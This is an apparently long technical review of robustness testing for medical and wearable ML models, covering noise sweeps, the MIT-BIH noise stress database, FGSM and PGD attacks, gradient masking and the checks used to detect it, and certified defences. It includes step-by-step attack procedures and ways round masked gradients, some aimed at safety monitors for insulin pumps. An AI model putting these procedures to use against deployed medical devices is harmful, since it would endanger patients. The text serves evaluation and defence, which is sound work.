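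*Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh, 2022) is an early medical study that ran both FGSM attacks and Gaussian noise sweeps on the same models. The models were safety monitors for artificial pancreas systems, in which a controller reads a glucose sensor and sets an insulin pump. The monitor is separate software that checks each insulin command and blocks any that seem likely to cause dangerously high or low glucose.

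The data came from 20 simulated patients. Zhou and colleagues used two glucose simulators, each paired with a different controller, and ran 8,800 simulations on each. They trained a plain fully connected network and an LSTM that read the last 30 minutes of data. They then trained a second version of each network, adding a penalty to the loss whenever the output disagreed with 12 domain-knowledge rules about unsafe commands. One rule is that any command other than stopping insulin is unsafe when glucose is below 70 mg/dL.

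The noise had σ between 0.1 and 1 standard deviation and was added only to the sensor readings. In the first simulator, it cut the LSTM's F1 score by 36.8% and the plain network's by 9.1%. In the second, the plain network's F1 score rose with the noise. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this network had been missing many hazards and that noise made it raise more alarms, some of which were correct. It also raised more false alarms, so the monitor became less trustworthy even as its F1 score rose. The EEG seizure detector described earlier instead reported fewer events as noise increased.

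For FGSM, ε ranged from 0.01 to 0.2. In one example, a tiny change turned a prediction of "unsafe" with 93% confidence into "safe" with almost 100%. The main measure was robustness error, the share of samples whose predicted class changed. For the networks trained without rules, robustness error was larger under FGSM than under noise. Perturbations made on a substitute network were about half as effective against the LSTM as those made from its own gradients.

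Adding the rules reduced robustness error by up to 22.2% on average under noise and 54.2% under FGSM. This may be because the rules depend on broad trends in glucose and insulin, so a network trained with them relies less on details that a small perturbation can change. The F1 scores on clean data only partly support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the improvement did not reduce accuracy.

| Monitor | First simulator | Second simulator |
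|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Plain network | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Plain network trained with rules | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| LSTM | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| LSTM trained with rules | 0.86 | 0.90 |

On clean data, the rules helped the plain network but lowered the LSTM's score by 7 points in one simulator and 5 in the other. The LSTM trained with rules still had the highest F1 score under attack, so a developer would have to decide whether that is worth more errors in ordinary use.

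The study gives only a rough comparison of random and adversarial damage. FGSM changed both the sensor readings and the insulin commands, while the noise changed only the readings, and most of the noise levels were larger than the largest ε. Random-sign noise on the same inputs, with the same ε, would have isolated the effect of the perturbation's direction. Robustness error also has a serious weakness, since a monitor that always outputs "safe" would have an error of zero.

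### A wrist sensor under two kinds of noise

A more recent study shows that a model can be insensitive to noise and still perform poorly. In *Hybrid Physics-AI Framework of Body Center of Mass Dynamics from Wrist-Worn Sensors*, Que, Breschi and Wang (2026) estimated the acceleration of the body's centre of mass from one motion sensor on the wrist. Ten healthy volunteers walked in six ways, including on a narrow beam and on stairs, and also sat down and stood up.

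Que and colleagues trained nine models on clean data, then added Gaussian noise to the test data at SNRs of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. One was a kinematic model, a set of equations with 27 adjustable parameters for how motion passes from the forearm through the upper arm and shoulder to the centre of mass. Two were small neural networks, and the other six were hybrids that combined a network with the kinematic model.

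The kinematic model did worst under Gaussian noise. Its R² fell rapidly and became strongly negative, meaning it did much worse than always outputting the average. Much of this is probably because its equations use angular acceleration, which the model calculates by subtracting neighbouring gyroscope readings and dividing by the time between them. If two readings have independent noise of size σ, their difference has noise of √2σ. At 100 samples a second, the calculation therefore turns gyroscope noise of 0.12 rad/s into an angular acceleration error of about 17 rad/s². Over an arm segment 0.3 metres long, that becomes a linear acceleration error of about 5 m/s², roughly half the acceleration due to gravity.

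Three approaches to combining the models gave very different results:

- **A network that corrects the kinematic model's output:** These hybrids also lost much of their accuracy, because the noisy estimate was part of their final answer.
- **Joint training, with both parts learning from the true acceleration:** These were generally accurate and lost performance gradually as the noise increased.
- **Joint training, with only the network learning from the true acceleration:** These barely changed as noise increased, but they were less accurate than the other hybrids even on clean data, and often less accurate than the kinematic model alone.

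Que and colleagues suggest that the hybrids in the last group, whose flat curves are not a sign of a good model, may respond less to any change in the input, including the real movements they are supposed to measure. They could not identify the cause. A robustness curve should show absolute performance as well as the loss from the clean score, because these hybrids would rank near the top on the loss alone.

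Que and colleagues also tested salt-and-pepper noise, which consists of occasional extreme values, to imitate spikes and lost data packets. The kinematic model performed well this time. The fully connected network and its jointly trained hybrids did worse than their LSTM counterparts, perhaps because an LSTM can use neighbouring samples to reduce the effect of a single bad one.

The kinematic model's recovery is surprising because R² depends on squared errors, and for a linear model, independent spikes and Gaussian noise of equal power produce the same squared error on average. The kinematic model also squares some angular velocities, which should make rare large spikes more harmful. Que and colleagues attribute the recovery to occasional spikes leaving the overall movement visible, but most likely the two kinds of noise did not have equal power at the same nominal SNR. The paper lists the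 SNR values without a unit and gives no rule for scaling the spikes.

The sweep also began at a severe level, 10 dB, where the noise is about a third of the size of the signal. The electronic noise of the earlier example accelerometer is at about 47 dB, so the noise in even the mildest test was about 70 times larger. These curves are more relevant to badly corrupted signals than to a working sensor.

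### Scores that rise with noise

Hospital ECGs record the heart's electrical activity from 12 views, called leads, while a smartwatch usually records only one. *From one to twelve* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to reconstruct the other 11 leads from that one. The researchers tested it on 2,158 hospital recordings and scored it by the correlation between the reconstructed and real leads.

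| Disturbance | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.673 |
| Gaussian noise, 10 dB | 0.686 |
| Gaussian noise, 5 dB | 0.674 |
| Gaussian noise, 0 dB | 0.611 |
| Slow drift, amplitude 0.2 | 0.705 |
| Slow drift, amplitude 0.5 | 0.680 |
| Slow drift, amplitude 1.0 | 0.617 |

The network scored slightly higher at 10 dB than on clean input, and higher still with mild drift. This could be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the clean score runs from 0.648 to 0.694, which includes the result at 10 dB but not the best result with drift. However, this interval describes how much the score might vary between different sets of recordings, and the clean and noisy tests used the same recordings. A suitable comparison would calculate the change in each patient's score and the uncertainty of the average change. Hu and colleagues do not report this calculation.

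If the increase is real, it would mean either that the network was making poor use of the clean signal or that correlation can rise without the reconstruction improving. Noise unrelated to the heart adds no useful information, so it can't improve the best possible reconstruction. Correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of a waveform, but the network was trained to minimise squared error, so noise could change the output in a way that raises the correlation without reducing the squared error.

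A rise in correlation is also weak evidence of better diagnosis. Hu and colleagues point out that typical reconstruction errors were at least as large as the 0.1 mV shift that doctors look for in a severe type of heart attack. Their noise table doesn't include diagnostic accuracy. They also stress that simulated noise can't replace recordings from real wearables.

*Chaotic Dynamics-Regulated Topological Learning for Patient-Specific Preictal State Identification* (2026) contains a similar result for EEG recorded before seizures. Accuracy was 0.956 on clean data, 0.963 at 30 dB and 0.948 at 0 dB. At 30 dB, the noise has a thousandth of the signal's power, so the small improvement is probably chance. The result at 0 dB is more puzzling, because accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when the noise was as powerful as the signal. The features may average out the noise very effectively,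 or the classifier may rely on some slow difference between recordings that has little to do with an approaching seizure.

### Why white noise is a poor stand-in for real disturbances

These tests add white Gaussian noise, which has equal power at all frequencies and is independent from sample to sample. Disturbances on the body usually have neither property. Baseline wander, the slow drift caused by breathing and movement, lies between about 0.05 and 1 Hz, according to *A Paralleled Multi-Task Learning-Based Framework for Single-Lead ECG Fine-Grained Noise Localization*. At 125 samples a second, white noise has less than 2% of its power in that range, so baseline wander with the same SNR has about 60 times as much power there.

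The device's filter determines whether baseline wander or Gaussian noise does more harm. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) compares the two on a heartbeat classifier at SNRs from 24 to 6 dB. The software's filter removed almost all the wander, so accuracy barely changed. Gaussian noise had little effect down to 12 dB, but at 6 dB it caused errors on rare types of beat and on beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Sweeping only white noise would not show what happens if the drift filter fails or a developer removes it.

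Correlated noise can also do much more damage than white noise of the same size, because its effects on the output don't cancel in the same way. Suppose 232 of the walking detector's 384 weights are positive and 152 are negative, so they add up to 1.6. A constant drift of 0.3 then moves the logit by 0.48, four times as much as white noise with σ = 0.3. With equal numbers of positive and negative weights, the same drift would have no effect. A disturbance that exactly followed the pattern of the weights would do as much damage as FGSM. Natural disturbances can therefore do more damage than a white-noise curve shows, even when they are no larger than the noise in the test.

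*ARTA* (2026), which concerns measuring the time between heartbeats, explains that electrode motion can produce transients resembling the QRS complex, the sharp spike of each heartbeat. A detector may then count a beat that never happened or miss a real one. White noise can blur the spike, but it is very unlikely to produce a convincing copy.

Some disturbances weaken or remove parts of the signal instead of adding to it. *Analysis of Autonomic Regulation in Cancer Survivors During Daily Physical Activity* (2026) describes how poor contact between skin and electrode weakens the ECG, and lists missing segments among the problems of real wearable recordings. A loose strap lets a motion sensor turn and swing with each step, so its errors, unlike independent noise, depend on how the person is walking.

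The effect of dropout is also hard to judge from SNR alone. If one channel reads zero for half a second of a six-second window, and the signal's power is even over time, the SNR for that channel and window is about 11 dB. White noise at the same SNR would make the signal rougher throughout the window without erasing any part of it. The exoskeleton's window lasts just over half a second, so the same dropout would erase almost everything from that sensor.

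White noise isn't always the easier test, though. Xiao's network estimates 13 missing EEG channels from four forehead electrodes. Its main spectral error was 0.671 on clean input, 0.665 with a half-second dropout, 0.679 when channel strengths varied by up to 20%, and 0.707 with bursts of muscle noise. It rose to 0.871 when Xiao combined all three disturbances and added white noise at 10 dB. Much of the increase probably came from the white noise, since the other disturbances had little effect alone. The error measure compares power on a logarithmic scale, which makes it very sensitive to noise at frequencies where EEG is weak. A measure based on wave amplitude might rank the disturbances differently.

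### Tests with recorded noise

Heart-monitor researchers have had an alternative to white noise since the 1980s. PhysioNet's MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database grew out of a 1984 paper by Moody, Muldrow and Mark, who proposed a noise stress test for software that detects abnormal heart rhythms. They recorded physically active volunteers with ordinary ECG equipment, but placed the electrodes on the limbs where the heartbeat didn't show up. The result was three half-hour recordings, one mostly of baseline wander, one mostly of muscle noise and one mostly of electrode motion.

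They then added the electrode-motion noise to two clean ECG recordings at 24, 18, 12, 6, 0 and −6 dB. Each test recording starts with five clean minutes, then alternates between two noisy minutes and two clean ones. Because the original ECG was clean, testers know where every heartbeat is, even when the noise makes the recording unreadable. PhysioNet says electrode motion is generally the most troublesome of the three, since it can look like abnormal beats and simple filters can't easily remove it.

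The database is still widely used, and MEDTEQ's *IEC 60601-2-47 (AAMI/ANSI EC 57) Databases* lists it among the test data for the standard on portable ECG monitors. Researchers now usually add its noise recordings to other ECGs. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-view Arrhythmia Classification from ECG* (2025) sensibly tests one classifier with white noise and with each of the three recorded types. Yanık also used both synthetic and recorded noise, in 15 tests of software that chose a filter according to signal quality. The software never beat the best fixed filter, partly because he had set the boundaries between good and poor quality on clean recordings, and they stopped being useful once he added noise.

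*DR-net-Mamba* (2026) suggests how the disturbances might compare in practice. To train a network that cleans up ECGs, it follows published recommendations and mixes baseline wander at a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.5 dB, muscle noise at 7.5 dB, electrode motion at 12.5 dB and white noise at 22.5 dB. The white noise has a hundredth of the power of the baseline wander, so a test that uses only white noise would cover the smallest part of this mixture.

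Recorded noise can also leak between training and test data, because there is only half an hour of each type. If a developer trains and tests on the same half-hour, the model can learn that particular noise. *DR-net-Mamba* takes its training noise from the first 15 minutes and its test noise from later parts. The classifier in *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* was trained at 24, 12 and 6 dB and tested with noise added by the same procedure. Its accuracy of over 99% at 12 dB is therefore better evidence of how it handles familiar noise than of how it would perform with a new electrode or a new wearer.

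A large number of test windows can also come from only a few people. *TrustFlow-ECG* (2026) uses 4,000 test windows, 20 for each combination of eight held-out ECG recordings, five types of disturbance and five SNRs. This is a good way to compare disturbances, but eight recordings can't establish how the model performs across patients. The original database draws on even fewer recordings, since all 12 of its noisy ECGs come from the same two clean ones.

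Adding recorded noise also can't reproduce a weakened signal or a missing segment, and it loses the link between motion noise and heart rate. Running shakes the electrodes and raises the heart rate at the same time, but a tester normally adds the noise at a random point in an unrelated ECG. To test these effects, a developer has to record people moving while they wear the actual device and a second, securely attached sensor that measures the heart's activity reliably.

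## Checking the test before believing the result

A flat robustness curve can mean that the model is robust or that the attack didn't work. If the gradient used by FGSM is zero or points the wrong way, the attack fails without warning, and the code still runs and produces an accuracy.

This has often misled experts on image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all supposedly able to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on gradient masking, where harmful perturbations still exist but the gradients don't lead the attack to them. Their improved attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

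Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote a checklist based on this experience in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They point out that FGSM's inventors designed it to demonstrate how linear neural networks are, not as a strong test of robustness. They advise never using it as the only attack.

### How a fragile model can pass

The simplest cause is a saturated output. The logistic walking detector used earlier had a logit of 2.0 for one window, and FGSM flipped its decision at ε = 0.26. Suppose a developer multiplies the detector's weights and any constant term by 10. This changes neither the decisions nor the ε needed to flip them. But the window's logit is now 20 and the probability of walking is 0.999999998, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The gradient of the loss, (p − 1)wᵢ, is then zero for every input, so FGSM leaves the window unchanged and the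 detector appears perfectly robust. Attacking the logit instead of the loss solves the problem, because the logit's gradient is just the weights.

Preprocessing can also remove the gradient. Wearables often round their readings to save memory, and a rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient there is zero. Thresholds and peak detectors cause similar problems. Athalye and colleagues' solution, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the real preprocessing to get the model's output, but calculates the gradient as if the preprocessing had left the signal unchanged. This works when the step's output is close to its input, as with rounding or denoising. For other steps, the tester needs a smooth function that behaves similarly, and should use it only to calculate the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used the substitute to run the model, the attack became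 much weaker or failed completely. BPDA gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than usual, and a single-step attack like FGSM is poorly suited to it.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two further causes. Some models change their input or units at random each time they run, so one gradient describes only one random draw. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws. Other models feed their output back through a network many times, which can make the gradient vanish or explode.

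Gradient masking is hardest to notice when a developer has trained the network on FGSM examples alone, because every operation is differentiable and the gradients look normal. The attacked windows used in training all lie a full step of ε from the clean ones. The network can learn to classify those correctly while still misclassifying windows with smaller perturbations. Suppose that moving every value by s in the FGSM direction changes the loss by 10s − 100s². The loss rises by 0.25 at s = 0.05 but returns to its original value at s = 0.1. An FGSM test at ε = 0.1 alone would therefore not reveal the network's weakness to smaller perturbations.

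Carlini and his co-authors say that many defences stop FGSM almost perfectly, and they warn against testing a model only with the attack used to train it. But single-step training doesn't always cause masking. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) added a penalty to the training loss to prevent it, then ran several of the checks described below. Iterated attacks did more damage than FGSM, attacks with full access to the model did more than black-box ones, and PGD did more as its budget grew. These results are all signs of useful gradients.

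### PGD step by step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. Each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π moves any value that has gone too far back to within ε of its clean value. The full procedure is:

1. Choose ε, a smaller step size α, and the number of steps.
2. Shift each value in the clean window by a random amount between −ε and ε.
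3. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current point.
4. Move every value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
5. Move any value that is more than ε from its clean value back to the nearest allowed value, and clip it to the sensor's range.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5.
7. Start again from several other random points, and keep the most harmful result for each window.

FGSM is PGD with a single step of size ε from the clean window. In the example above, PGD with steps of 0.01 from the clean window would climb to about s = 0.05 and stay there, because the slope reverses beyond that point.

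The attack needs large enough steps, or enough of them, to cross the permitted range. From a random start, a value may need to travel 2ε. With ε = 0.1 and a step size of α = 0.01, this takes 20 steps, and 40 would leave room for changes of direction. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack does more damage. If it does, the original run had too few steps. They also report that at least ten random starts have worked well in earlier research.

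Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images, and the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much worse perturbations. The same may be true of many wearable models, but masking can make the gradients useless to both PGD and FGSM, so a model that withstands PGD may still be fragile.

For a regressor, the tester can replace the loss with the estimate itself and run PGD once upward and once downward, as with FGSM.

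### The checks

The checks on the altered input and the direction of the output are basic tests of the code. The other checks come from the two papers by Athalye, Carlini and their co-authors.

| What should happen | Likely fault if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| The model's input changes by the intended amount in every channel | The software skipped the perturbation, or a later step removed it |
| An attack meant to raise the output raises it, and one meant to lower it lowers it | Reversed sign or wrong label |
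| FGSM does more damage than random-sign noise with the same ε | Zero or masked gradients |
| PGD does at least as much damage as FGSM | Too few steps, a bad step size or masked gradients |
| Doubling the number of PGD steps makes little difference | The attack stopped too early |
| Damage grows with ε | Overshooting or masked gradients |
| A very large ε reduces accuracy to guessing or below | The attack doesn't work |
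| Attacks without access to the gradients do no more damage than PGD | Masked gradients |

It helps to work out in advance what counts as a very large ε. For inputs that run from 0 to 1, 0.5 is enough, because it lets the attacker turn any input into the plain grey image described earlier. A standardised signal has no fixed limits, but once ε is as large as the largest absolute value in the window, the attacker can replace the whole window with zeros. FGSM may not find this perturbation, so the tester should also try PGD or give the model the flat window directly.

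Damage should grow with ε because a larger ε allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. If FGSM does less damage at 0.1 than at 0.05, the model isn't safer at 0.1, and the tester should count any window that failed at 0.05 as a failure at 0.1 too.

A window counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose FGSM makes the model misclassify 40 windows out of 100 and PGD makes it misclassify 60, with 30 windows in both groups. An attacker who chose the better attack for each window could make the model misclassify 70, so the model is robust on at most 30 windows, not the 40 left after PGD alone.

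Comparing FGSM with random noise takes little compute, and some published results would fail this check. Naik and colleagues tested a monitor for tampered sensor readings, and it scored lower under Gaussian noise than under an FGSM perturbation twice as large. For a more thorough check, Carlini and his co-authors recommend trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on each of about a hundred inputs. Random noise is much weaker than a working attack, so if it succeeds where PGD failed, that is strong evidence of a problem.

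The last check in the table needs an attack that doesn't use the model's own gradients. One option is to build the perturbation on a similar model. Mode and Hoque's power and share-price forecasters would have failed this check, since perturbations made on one network did more damage to another than perturbations made with that second network's own gradients. Another option is to estimate the gradient by raising and lowering each input value slightly and rerunning the model. The changes must be large enough that rounding doesn't erase them. For the exoskeleton's 912 inputs, this takes 1,824 runs per window, which is practical for such a small network. If the estimate disagrees with the gradient from the software, the tester has found the fault directly.

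Some researchers have dismissed these checks as irrelevant to their claims. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes how correcting one line of code broke a published defence called Sabre, and includes replies to the criticism that Sabre's evaluation had skipped standard checks. One reply was that random noise lay outside the threat model, which covered only attacks that use gradients. This misunderstands the check, which uses random noise to test the gradient attack. If the noise does more harm than the gradient attack, the gradient attack isn't working.

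Another reply was that iterated attacks would beat single-step ones if they altered only correctly classified inputs. This at least points to a real flaw that PGD code can have, since an attack that keeps changing an input after the model misclassifies it may make the model classify it correctly again. Saving the most harmful point found during the attack prevents this.

Carlini and his co-authors say that a model can pass every check and still be fragile. They ask testers to think about how each particular model might cause an attack to fail, as well as working through the list.

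### Reversed attacks on a seizure detector

RobustSeiz shows why these checks matter. Mohammadi and Zarei demonstrated their framework on SeizureTransformer, a detector with publicly available weights, using hospital recordings that contained 340 seizures. On clean recordings, the detector caught 57% of seizures (a sensitivity of 0.57) and raised 16.7 false alarms per 24 hours. Heavy Gaussian noise lowered both its sensitivity and its false alarm rate.

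They also ran FGSM and PGD in two modes. "Decrease" was meant to push the detector's output towards "no seizure", and "increase" towards "seizure". Each cell gives the sensitivity before the slash and the number of false alarms per 24 hours after it.

| Attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, "decrease" | 0.95 / 241 | 1.00 / 249 | 1.00 / 253 |
| PGD, "decrease" | 0.98 / 247 | 1.00 / 286 | 1.00 / 268 |
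| FGSM, "increase" | 0.54 / 23.5 | 0.58 / 124 | 0.71 / 192 |
| PGD, "increase" | 0.49 / 21.6 | 0.46 / 20.3 | 0.39 / 8.7 |

The "decrease" attacks should have hidden seizures from the detector, but it found nearly all the seizures and raised a false alarm about every six minutes. Mohammadi and Zarei don't comment on this. They present the appendix with these results as a check that the software runs from end to end, and its numbers as illustrations rather than claims about the detector. The explanations below are inferences from their tables, except where they give their own.

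The most likely cause is a reversed sign in the attack code, which would also explain why PGD in "increase" mode lowered sensitivity. FGSM in "increase" mode raised it at large ε, but one big step can easily overshoot and disrupt the signal in a way that triggers alarms.

A reversed sign may not be the only fault. If "increase" really pushed the output towards "no seizure", an attack with full access to the model should have hidden far more seizures. The opposite attack was almost completely effective at ε = 0.01, yet under this one the detector still found 39% of seizures at ε = 1. The detector's false alarms also rose at first, from 16.7 to 21.6, perhaps because the attack split some long false alarms into several short ones. Printing the seizure probability for a single window before and after each attack would have shown which way the attack pushed the output.

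Mohammadi and Zarei's PGD settings are also a problem. They used ten steps of 0.01, so the attack could move a value by at most 0.1 from its starting point. If it started from the clean window, the results should be identical for every ε of 0.1 or more, but they aren't.

The PGD attack may have started with a random shift of up to ε, as is standard. At ε = 1, that shift has a root-mean-square size of 0.58, and the attack's ten steps could do little to change it. The shift is about as strong as Gaussian noise at 5 dB, which gave a sensitivity of 0.44 and 6.2 false alarms. PGD in "increase" mode gave a sensitivity of 0.39 and 8.7 false alarms, so much of the attack's apparent effect may come from random noise.

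Many other settings had no effect. The four band-pass filters and 15 kinds of low-frequency noise from poor electrode contact left the scores unchanged to every digit reported. Sixteen kinds of baseline drift gave results identical to one another, with 16.9 false alarms. Some of these results could be legitimate. Re-referencing each electrode to the average of all electrodes also changed nothing, but the recordings were already referenced that way. The detector may also have its own filter that removes slow drift.

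The results for the band-pass filters are harder to explain, because a second analysis shows that the filters can affect the detector. Mohammadi and Zarei ran the detector five times on each recording from ten of the patients, switching off random units each time, and measured how often the runs labelled a moment as a seizure. The average was 3.1% on clean recordings and between 5.8% and 12.5% with the filters. Filters that change the output that much should have changed at least a few detections in the main test, so the software probably didn't apply them there.

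Removing two electrodes had the opposite pattern. In the main test, the detector produced no detections and no false alarms when either the pair at the back of the head or the pair at the sides was zeroed. In the second analysis, the average barely changed, at 3.3% and 3.7%, and the detector still produced false alarms, even though the ten patients in that analysis were also in the main test.

Mohammadi and Zarei's only explanation, given in their limitations section, is that shifts such as extreme channel loss can break models with strict requirements for the electrode layout. They say readers should treat such shifts as tests of the configuration. But losing two of 19 electrodes is hardly extreme, and the framework already fills missing electrodes with zeros in some ordinary recordings. The cause may be a division by zero. If the software divides each channel by its standard deviation,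 a channel of zeros produces an invalid number, which can spread through the network until nothing crosses the alarm threshold.

The second analysis probably left out the attacks too. The average stayed between 3.0% and 3.8% in the "decrease" tests, even though the detector raised a large number of alarms. In the repeated runs, the detector labelled falsely flagged moments as seizures 76% of the time on clean recordings, but only 3% to 5% of the time in these attack tests. If the repeated runs used the original windows, as seems likely, they can't be used to measure how confident the detector was under attack.

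The Gaussian noise results are much more believable. They change gradually with the noise level and match the second analysis, in which the average fell to 0.6% at 0 dB. For the other tests, it would be worth saving the model's input and measuring how much it changed before drawing any conclusion. Some of the simulated equipment differences may never have reached the detector, which also undermines Mohammadi and Zarei's argument that such simulations can replace a test on another hospital's recordings.

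### Over 90% accuracy at ε = 0.5

*Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (June 2026) reports accuracies of 99.9% for its own network and 90.5% for DeepConvNet under FGSM at ε = 0.5. As explained earlier, neither can be a worst-case result.

The study tested several values of ε, and accuracy fell as ε rose for all four networks, as expected. But all four scored higher at ε = 0.1 than on clean images. SleepEEGNet rose from 24.9%, about chance for four classes, to 44.7%, which is another possible sign of label leaking.

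The paper describes PGD and says the study used it, but reports results only for FGSM. It doesn't compare the attack with random noise, and it leaves black-box and transfer attacks to future work. So the study ran only one of the standard checks, the one on rising ε. It also used an ε large enough for the check on extreme perturbations, but treated the failed check as evidence of robustness.

Another column in the same table gives much more ordinary results. It lists accuracy "after attack", without stating ε, as 73.0% for the study's own network and between 1.4% and 6.2% for the other three. The paper doesn't make this clear, but these scores may come from the original networks, and the columns for each ε from networks trained on FGSM examples. If so, the study tested those networks with the same attack it had used to train them, and the lower scores better show how the original networks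 respond. A PGD test would have been the obvious next step.

### A certificate for the wrong property

A certificate avoids the problem of weak attacks because it is a mathematical proof covering every perturbation up to a given size. But the property it proves may not be the one that matters to a patient.

*When Certificates Fail* (July 2026) tested this on nine people who imagined moving their left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. EEGNet, a small network, identified the imagined movement from their EEG with 59.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. PGD with 40 steps and two random starts lowered the accuracy by 25.7 percentage points at ε = 0.25. The certificate still passed for all nine people at every budget tested.

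The certificate uses a Lipschitz constant, L, chosen so that if the input moves by a distance of at most ε, the network's outputs move by at most Lε. The study calculated L by multiplying a limit for each layer, then checked that the outputs had moved by no more than Lε. If L is correct, this check can't fail, however many answers the attack changes. Passing it is therefore evidence that L was calculated correctly, but it doesn't show that the network is robust.

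An answer can be certified only if L is small enough compared with the margin, which is the difference between the logit of the correct class and the next highest logit. When the logits move by a total distance of Lε, the difference between two of them can change by up to √2·Lε, so the answer is safe if the margin is larger than that. If the margin is 3, L is 40 and ε is 0.25, the margin could change by as much as 14.1, so there is no guarantee. L would have to be below 8.5. When the study applied this stricter test, it could not certify any answer at any nonzero ε.

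The title is slightly misleading, because the certificate that failed never guaranteed correct answers. The stricter test gave the right warning, but it may have been too pessimistic, since multiplying the limits for each layer usually gives a value of L far above the true one. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that tighter estimates might certify some answers.

The damage wasn't specific to EEGNet, since two older methods without deep networks lost 33.5 and 24.4 points at ε = 0.25. Shuffling the training labels as a control reduced accuracy on clean data to 21.8%, close to guessing, which makes it unlikely that the original scores came from a leak between training and test data.

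The same EEGNet models also faced Gaussian noise. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| ε for PGD, or noise strength | PGD | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 11.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 25.7 | 16.2 |
| 0.50 | 42.3 | 30.9 |

The PGD and noise columns may use very different scales, so the results may not mean that PGD is only slightly worse than noise. It's unclear from the paper whether ε limits the change to each value or the length of the whole perturbation (the square root of the summed squared changes). The layer limits behind L are for length, and the random perturbations in a related test were also set by length. The noise strength is presumably a standard deviation for each value.

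Four seconds of EEG from 22 channels at 250 samples a second contains 22,000 values, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 has an L2 norm of about 37. A PGD perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.25 would be almost 150 times smaller and still do more damage.

That reading is probably right. If PGD could instead change every value by 0.25, its perturbation would be about as large as the noise and should have done far more damage than it did. Zhang and Wu reversed nearly all of EEGNet's answers on other tasks with a single step of 0.1 per value. Until we know the norm, we can't use the table to compare the damage from PGD with the damage from noise.

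### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses Gaussian noise to certify the answer itself. Instead of running the classifier once, the device runs it on many copies of the window, each with fresh noise of strength σ, and chooses the most common answer. If that answer wins with probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, no perturbation shorter than R can change the result, where

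R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. If we assume the worst, that the runner-up gets all the remaining votes, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

For a linear classifier, a window at distance d from the decision boundary stays on the correct side under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ with probability p_A = Φ(d/σ), so d can be calculated from p_A. By the theorem behind the method, no classifier with the same p_A has a smaller safe distance than a linear one.

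Suppose a classifier reads windows the same size as the exoskeleton's, with 16 channels of 57 samples. At σ = 0.5, it gives the same answer for 930 of 1,000 noisy copies of a window. With 99.9% confidence, p_A is at least about 0.90, so R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The certified radius of 0.64 covers any attack that changes each of the 912 values by up to 0.64/√912, or 0.021, as well as larger changes to fewer values. The typical offset listed for the Bosch sensor is 0.02 g. A constant error of that size in one channel of the example accelerometer shifts 57 values by about 0.08 each. The resulting perturbation has a length of 0.59, just inside the radius. The same error in two channels has a length of 0.84 and falls outside it.

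The certificate guarantees that the model's answer won't change, even if that answer is wrong. It also applies only to the windows tested. Carlini and his co-authors note that such proofs in general don't extend to examples outside the certified set.

An ordinary noise sweep doesn't provide this guarantee, because the certificate applies to the vote and not to the original model. To use the vote, the device would have to run its network perhaps 1,000 times for every window, which could be too slow or drain the battery. The network also has to be accurate on noisy input. EEGNet's accuracy fell to 28.5% at a noise strength of 0.5, barely above guessing, so a developer would first have to retrain it on noisy recordings.

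## Perturbations that fit the body and the sensor

A correctly implemented FGSM attack can still produce a signal that no limb, heart or sensor would. The perturbation has only two levels, +ε and −ε, so it jumps by 2ε wherever the gradient changes sign between neighbouring samples. On an ECG, it looks like an irregular square wave added to the heartbeat.

Suppose the angle readings from an ankle exoskeleton have a standard deviation of 8 degrees. FGSM with ε = 0.1 then moves each reading by 0.8 degrees. If the perturbation changes direction between two samples a hundredth of a second apart, the angle changes by an extra 1.6 degrees, equivalent to an extra 160 degrees per second of ankle rotation. The gyroscopes on the foot and shank measure the same rotation, but FGSM at the same ε changes each of their readings by only about 7 degrees per second, so the altered angle and gyroscope readings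 are inconsistent.

This matters less for a diagnostic test than for a security claim. A diagnostic test checks whether any change within ε can make the model fail. A model that withstands every such change also withstands the realistic ones, though a failure may come from a change that could never occur. A security claim depends on what an attacker can deliver, so the test has to include the limits that the body, the sensor and the attacker's access impose.

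### Smooth changes to a heartbeat

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a network that had won a public competition to detect atrial fibrillation from single-lead ECGs. Standard PGD produced square edges, so they built smoothness into the attack:

x' = x + (θ∗K₁ + θ∗K₂ + … + θ∗Kₘ)/m

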